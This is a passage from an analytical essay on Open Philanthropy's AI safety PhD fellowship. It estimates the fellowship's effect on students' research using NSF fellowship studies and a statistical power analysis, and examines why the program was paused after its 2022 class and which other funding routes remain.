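An award is more likely to change a student's research if it replaces a job on someone else's project than if it replaces another fellowship. At least 13 of the 41 fellows had another award during their PhD. Hendrycks and Mu had NSF fellowships, Choi had a Canadian scholarship from 2020 to 2023, Lydia Liu had a Microsoft fellowship, and Clare Lyle was at Oxford on a Rhodes scholarship. The other eight were Aditi Raghunathan, Frances Ding, Perez and the five who shared funding with the Future of Life Institute.

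Open Philanthropy's money probably gave these students less additional freedom than its size suggests. In 2021, an NSF fellowship paid a stipend of $34,000 and gave the university another $12,000 each year for three years. The NSF award alone meant that advisers didn't have to fund these students' salaries during those years. Open Philanthropy's fellowship would mainly have added $6,000 to the annual stipend, a research budget, and support for the later years of the degree.

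The other 28 fellows may also have had awards that their profiles did not mention. If they did not, most would presumably have worked as research or teaching assistants, and the fellowship could have substantially changed how they spent their time. It could also have affected other people in their labs, because an adviser whose student has outside funding can spend grant money on someone else. One adviser told Graddy-Reed and colleagues that having an NSF fellow had allowed the lab to pursue a new direction.

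The Future of Life Institute addresses this problem by accepting current PhD students only if they would not otherwise have funding for research on existential safety. Applicants can exaggerate their need, but the rule at least directs money to students whose topic depends on it. Open Philanthropy was open to students who already had funding, which made sense if it wanted the best people in its community but made each award less likely to change what someone worked on.

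### Comparing winners with near misses

A better way to measure the fellowship's influence is to compare fellows with applicants who nearly won. Both groups are talented and wanted the award, so a later difference between them is more likely to come from the award.

Graddy-Reed and colleagues could do this for NSF's fellowship because NSF publishes the names of applicants who receive an honorable mention but no money. They matched winners from 1995 to 2005 with honorable mentions on field, type of university, application year, earlier publications and other characteristics. They then followed the 3,678 matched students, split almost equally between the two groups, from five years before the application to ten years after it.

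The benefits of winning were modest for an award worth $138,000 at 2021 rates. Winning raised the chance of finishing the PhD by 2.5 percentage points and the chance of taking a postdoctoral position by 5.7 points. It had no clear effect on whether students went straight into a tenure-track job. Winners' output, adjusted for the number of authors on each paper, rose by about 11 percent of the average.

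Among students in the top tenth for publications, winning the award did not increase the number of papers. This result is hard to interpret, and so hard to apply to the fellowship's unusually strong winners, because the researchers defined the top tenth partly by what students published after the award. Of the award's winners, 12 percent were in the top tenth, compared with 7 percent of honorable mentions. The award may have helped some students into that group, and a comparison within the group would miss that benefit.

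Winners were also 4.2 points more likely to publish with their adviser. This suggests that a fellowship doesn't necessarily isolate students, and that students with their own money don't necessarily move away from their adviser's interests. Graddy-Reed and colleagues did not measure whether winners changed topic, so their results don't show whether a fellowship can turn students towards a neglected subject.

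Open Philanthropy could run a similar study if it kept its rankings of applicants. Researchers who did not know who had won could read each person's papers from five years later and judge whether the person worked mainly on safety. The comparison would be imperfect, since fellows presumably looked better to the selectors than near misses did, perhaps because they showed more interest in alignment. Some near misses may also have received safety funding elsewhere, which would hide part of the fellowship's effect.

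### How large an effect could such a study find?

Suppose the study has 40 fellows and 40 near misses, and 20 percent of the near misses (eight people) later work on safety. The researchers use a standard test with a 5 percent significance level, so it would find a difference only 5 percent of the time if the award had no effect. They also want 80 percent power, which is an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect.

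The smallest effect they can reliably detect depends on how much the difference between the groups would vary by chance, which the standard error measures. If 48 percent of fellows work on safety, then:

standard error = √[(0.20 × 0.80 + 0.48 × 0.52) / 40] ≈ 0.101

The observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors to be significant. For this to happen 80 percent of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

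(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.101 ≈ 0.28

The study could reliably detect only an increase of at least 28 points in the share of fellows in safety research, from 20 percent (eight people) to 48 percent (about 19). The next table shows how often it would detect smaller effects. Its cost column divides the program's $8.7 million by the number of extra safety researchers.

| Fellows who work on safety | Extra safety researchers | Cost of each | Chance that the study detects the effect |
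|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 2 | $4.4 million | 8% |
| 30% | 4 | $2.2 million | 18% |
| 40% | 8 | $1.1 million | 52% |
| 48% | 11 | $0.8 million | 80% |

A funder who thought that one very good alignment researcher could justify an entire class might be satisfied if the fellowship led four more fellows to work on safety. The study would fail to detect an effect of that size about four times in five. If 12 of the 40 fellows and eight of the 40 near misses worked on safety, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect would run from a 9-point fall to a 29-point rise, so the result would not show that the fellowship had failed.

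Comparing the fellows with 160 near misses instead of 40 would lower the smallest reliably detectable share only from 48 to about 44 percent, because there are so few fellows. Near misses further down the list would also be less similar to the fellows. Reliably detecting a rise from 20 to 30 percent would take about 290 people in each group. At the fellowship's average of eight a year, Open Philanthropy would have needed about 35 years to fund that many.

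Most of the 2022 class were already working on safety. If the applicants who narrowly missed out were too, the award could not have raised the proportion much. It might instead have kept people in the field or let them do better research, but counting topics would not show this.

Researchers could learn more from the same 80 people by measuring the share of each person's papers that concerned safety in each year before and after they applied. This would detect partial changes like Choi's and account for how much safety work each person was already doing. They could also interview fellows and near misses about the decisions behind those changes. Interviews would not produce a precise estimate, but they might reveal whether an adviser, a job offer or a fellows' retreat came first.

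## Why was there no class after 2022?

Open Philanthropy paused the fellowship after the 2022 class and has apparently never given a public reason. The most likely cause is a lack of staff. Three people who worked on its technical AI safety grants left in 2021, and the colleague who took over the fellowship later moved to a different team. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 made staff time and money scarcer, but it probably came too late to have started the pause.

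### The notice on the fellowship's page

Open Philanthropy's only official statement is one sentence on its *AI Fellowship* page, where it wrote that it would not accept new applications "this year" and that the fellowship was "on pause until further notice". The notice is undated, but Open Philanthropy must have posted it after October 29, 2021, when applications for the last class closed. It probably did so before autumn 2023, because it left the fellowship off a list of its open programs from that year. No class has followed in the four and a half years since April 2022.

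Most of the page seems to date from the last round, since it names Nick Beckstead, who left in 2021, as one of two staff members who would read applications. It describes a narrower aim than the yearly announcements did. Open Philanthropy wanted students whose work would make a global catastrophe from advanced AI less likely. In a two-page statement, applicants had to either propose research that Open Philanthropy considered directly valuable or show careful reasoning about how their work related to those risks.

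Open Philanthropy expected to fund three to eight people a year on these terms, but it chose 11. Even if the five whose cost it shared count as half each, the total is 8.5, slightly above that range. A shortage of good applicants is therefore an unlikely reason for the pause.

### Who was left to run it

Daniel Dewey led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grantmaking at first, and Catherine Olsson had joined him by about 2019. By 2020 or 2021, Beckstead was managing both of them and Asya Bergal, who spent half her time on the team. Dewey, Olsson and Beckstead all left in 2021. Before leaving, Beckstead investigated a $175,000 grant that Open Philanthropy made to Dewey after Dewey had left. It funded writing to help junior researchers see how they could contribute to alignment, so Dewey was still working on the fellowship's broader purpose after he stopped running it.

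Nobody was in overall charge for a while. Holden Karnofsky handled the larger grants, including those to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies alignment. Bergal handled smaller ones, including the fellowship and a call for research proposals that Beckstead had started. Karnofsky then left grantmaking to work on AI risk more directly, and Bergal moved full-time to capacity building. The exact date of her move isn't public, so it's unclear whether anyone was responsible for the fellowship in autumn 2022.

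Ajeya Cotra, until then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, began making technical safety grants in October or November 2022. FTX collapsed almost immediately afterwards, and many projects lost money they were counting on from a large fund its founders had set up for work on the long-term future. Open Philanthropy invited these projects to apply to it for funding, though it warned in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* (2022) that it might turn down a sizeable fraction of them. These applications soon took up all of Cotra's time, and she did not return to more normal grantmaking until late January 2023.

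In a forum comment from September 2023, Bergal wrote that Cotra was the only person working full-time on technical safety grants, and that Open Philanthropy had no open call for research in that area. A month later Luke Muehlhauser, who led its AI governance grants, explained the shortage of staff in Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), a question-and-answer session about a hiring round. He wrote that the first alignment grantmakers had left and that it had been "hard to find technical folks who want to focus on grantmaking". Cotra had just hired her first colleague, Max Nadeau.

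### The order of events

The application deadline fell in late October in 2019, 2020 and 2021. GradFund lists October 25 for 2019, UCSB GradPost lists October 26 for 2020, and Bergal gave October 29 for 2021 in a message she posted two weeks before the deadline. On the same schedule, a 2022 round would have opened by mid-October and closed by the end of the month.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 25, 2019 | Applications close for the 2020 class |
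| October 26, 2020 | Applications close for the 2021 class |
| 2021 | Dewey, Olsson and Beckstead leave Open Philanthropy |
| October 29, 2021 | Applications close for the 2022 class |
| April 2022 | Open Philanthropy announces 11 fellows, the last class |
| October 2022 | The usual month for applications passes with no known call |
| October or November 2022 | Cotra begins making technical safety grants |
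| November 2022 | FTX collapses, and Open Philanthropy pauses most new longtermist commitments |
| About the end of December 2022 | The funding pause ends |
| Late January 2023 | Cotra returns to more normal grantmaking |
| September 2023 | Open Philanthropy has no open call for technical safety research |

If no call for applications opened in October 2022, Open Philanthropy had already let the round lapse before FTX collapsed, so neither the collapse nor the funding pause can have been the original cause.

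This argument's weak point is that it depends on a missing document. Open Philanthropy may have planned a later deadline that year and dropped the plan in November. It is less likely to have opened a round in October and then withdrawn it, because its policy during the funding pause was to leave existing calls open and postpone evaluating most of the applications. A call from that October would also probably have left some trace.

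### How much work was a round?

Each applicant sent a two-page statement, a CV and up to three letters of recommendation. The 397 applications for the 2021 class would have included almost 800 pages of statements and up to about 1,200 letters. At half an hour per application, reading them all once would take about 200 hours, or five working weeks. Machine learning researchers from outside Open Philanthropy also read statements, but someone had to recruit them, weigh their opinions, and look after the fellows for up to five years.

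That is manageable for a team of three or four, but for one person with many other grants to make, it is a lot of work to give away a fairly small amount of money. Open Philanthropy recommended roughly $25 million in technical safety grants in 2022, and the last class cost $1.84 million, about 7 percent of that. At that class's average cost per fellow, Open Philanthropy would have had to choose about 150 students to give away $25 million.

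The $25 million was considerably more than the annual total in the several years before, when the team had more people. So the departures did not stop Open Philanthropy from funding technical safety, but they probably pushed it towards grants that moved more money for each hour of work. A competition with hundreds of applicants moves little money for each hour of work.

But lack of staff is a better explanation for the missed round in 2022 than for the years since. Open Philanthropy ran other programs for individuals in 2023, including undergraduate scholarships with fixed deadlines and a fellowship for people who organize university groups. Bergal could have taken the PhD fellowship with her to capacity building, where it would have fitted quite well. The technical team also grew later. Someone must have decided, or at least assumed, that bringing the fellowship back was not worth the effort.

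### The higher bar for funding

Money is a plausible reason there was no class after 2022. Karnofsky described how Open Philanthropy reset its funding standards in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023), where "longtermist" covers its grants on AI risk, biosecurity and growing the effective altruism community. Staff ranked nearly all the grants they had made in these areas over the previous 18 months by how much they would want to make each one again, then sorted them into tiers. From then on, they would fund anything at least as good as tier 4, and tier 5 only under certain conditions.

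About 40 percent of the money from those 18 months went to grants in tier 4 or better, and about 70 percent to tier 5 or better. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55 percent would have met the new bar. He stressed that the rest were not bad grants. The bar had risen because other funders had less to give and there were more good projects.

The fellowship would have had trouble meeting two of the conditions for tier 5. The grant should not take long to investigate, and staff should be wary of implying very long-term support, since the bar might rise again. Selecting the fellows took months, and the fellowship promised them funding until the end of their fifth year. If the fellowship was in tier 5, these conditions favored dropping it, though they wouldn't have mattered in tier 4 or above.

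The 18 months almost certainly included April 2022, so Open Philanthropy probably ranked the last class. That ranking would be the closest thing to an evaluation of the fellowship, but the list is private. Forum readers asked Karnofsky to publish it, and people from several funded organizations offered to have their own tiers made public. Others thought readers would mistake a judgment of one grant for a judgment of the whole organization.

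The budget was under pressure from more than FTX, which complicates the order of events. Karnofsky had already pointed to the fall in the share price of Meta, which owns Facebook and was the source of much of Moskovitz's fortune. That fall began early in 2022, well before the usual month for applications, so Open Philanthropy could have been looking for savings by then. Even so, Karnofsky expected total longtermist funding to stay flat or rise in the coming years. In October 2023, Cotra thought more staff would let her team double its grants, so by then staff were clearly scarcer than money.

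### Two programs whose endings Open Philanthropy explained

Open Philanthropy has said more about why it ended other programs. Its *The Century Fellowship* describes a two-year award, starting at $100,000 a year, for people early in their careers who wanted to work on problems that could affect the long-term future. Like the PhD students, Century fellows could change their plans freely. Applications closed for the last time in September 2023. Open Philanthropy said the decision to end the program had little to do with recent changes in funding. It had come to think that shorter grants, or grants for specific activities, made more sense in almost all cases, so a separate program was an inefficient use of staff time.

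The same reasoning applies even more strongly to the PhD fellowship, which lasted up to five years and required only that fellows stay in a PhD program. This reasoning is the best evidence for the idea that Open Philanthropy had stopped favoring long, unrestricted awards. But the explanation came almost a year after the missed round, and the staff may have reached that view only after the round was missed.

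There is less evidence that Open Philanthropy thought a PhD was too slow a way to help. The worry would be reasonable, since many people came to expect powerful AI sooner after ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, but the usual application season had already passed by then. More importantly, Open Philanthropy kept paying for graduate degrees through another program, which it probably wouldn't have done if it had lost faith in them generally.

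The second program ending that Open Philanthropy explained came in 2025, when it handed its funding for most university AI safety groups to Kairos, a nonprofit that works to grow the field. Open Philanthropy still thought the groups were extremely valuable. It said it wanted to move its small grant programs elsewhere when it could, and that Kairos could support student organizers more actively than it had. Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship offers organizers mentorship as well as funding, at roughly the standard Open Philanthropy had used (*Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, 2025).

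The PhD fellowship had similar problems. It made many small awards, and it was supposed to give fellows a community as well as a stipend, which takes continuing work. Open Philanthropy never announced a handover, although the Future of Life Institute was an obvious candidate, since it already ran a very similar award and had just shared the cost of five fellows. With the university groups, Open Philanthropy named a successor and gave its reasons on the day it stopped, but for the fellowship it left only an undated notice. The fellowship seems more likely to have lapsed because nobody was free to run it than because staff reviewed it and chose to end it, although they could have left the same notice after a quiet decision.

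### Paying for students through their professors

Open Philanthropy could also support students through grants to their professors, which was mainly how it had supported them before the fellowship. A staff member pointed out in the *AMA* that such grants can also pay for computing, engineers and data labeling, which are often hard to fund with government money.

A small team can manage one grant to a good lab much more easily than a worldwide competition. But students lose the independence of having their own funding, and a student whose supervisor has no interest in alignment gains nothing.

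By 2025 Open Philanthropy was funding research on a far larger scale. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, it expected to spend about $40 million in five months, more than four times the estimated cost of all five classes of fellows. It was open to anything from small grants for access to AI models to the founding of new research organizations. This helps explain why nobody revived the fellowship, but not why the round was missed, because Open Philanthropy still had no such call open in September 2023.

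### Where a student could apply instead

Open Philanthropy's closest replacement for the fellowship was a separate program that already existed when the fellowship stopped. It paid for graduate study and other early-career steps, and everyone who applied in the fellowship's last round was automatically considered for it. Open Philanthropy later offered much the same support to people at any career stage through *Career Development and Transition Funding*, whose grants can include tuition. This program accepted applications all year and aimed to answer within about six weeks, while fellowship applicants had waited almost six months.

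This program also took in applicants from the Technology Policy Fellowship, which placed people in US government offices and think tanks. When Open Philanthropy ended that fellowship, it suggested they apply for career funding. Merging several specialized awards into one would save staff time, which may be part of why Open Philanthropy left the PhD fellowship on pause.

Career funding is for people who want careers that reduce global catastrophic risks or otherwise improve the long-term future, which suits committed safety researchers. A talented student with only a mild interest in safety, like many members of the first classes, would have much less reason to apply, and would not join a yearly class of fellows who might strengthen that interest. Open Philanthropy kept paying for doctorates but largely gave up its original strategy of backing talented students who were not yet committed to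 safety.

The Future of Life Institute was the main alternative outside Open Philanthropy. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021) advertised the first round of the Institute's fellowships to people who would start a PhD in 2022, and said it was not aimed at existing students. A year later, Chen and Jin (2022), who both held awards from the two funders, recommended the second round to other students. By then the Institute also accepted some existing PhD students. The deadline was November 15, 2022, so students who could not find Open Philanthropy's fellowship that autumn could still apply to the Institute's.

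This award may have made the pause easier to accept, but it is a weak explanation for the pause. The Institute had announced its first round before Open Philanthropy's last one opened, and Open Philanthropy went ahead anyway. The Institute's stricter requirements also excluded many of the students Open Philanthropy wanted to reach.

That route is now closed as well. The Future of Life Institute announced in *Fellowships* that it would take no applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsidered the program's direction, and it gave no date for a return. A student hoping to start a safety PhD in 2027 can't apply to either funder that shared the cost of fellows in 2022.

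AI companies now have their own fellowships. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, who work with its mentors on questions it considers a priority. In 2026, OpenAI opened a program that provides a monthly stipend, computing and mentorship, and fellows are expected to produce a paper, benchmark or dataset by the end. Both programs began too late to have influenced the pause, and they fund a research project rather than a degree.
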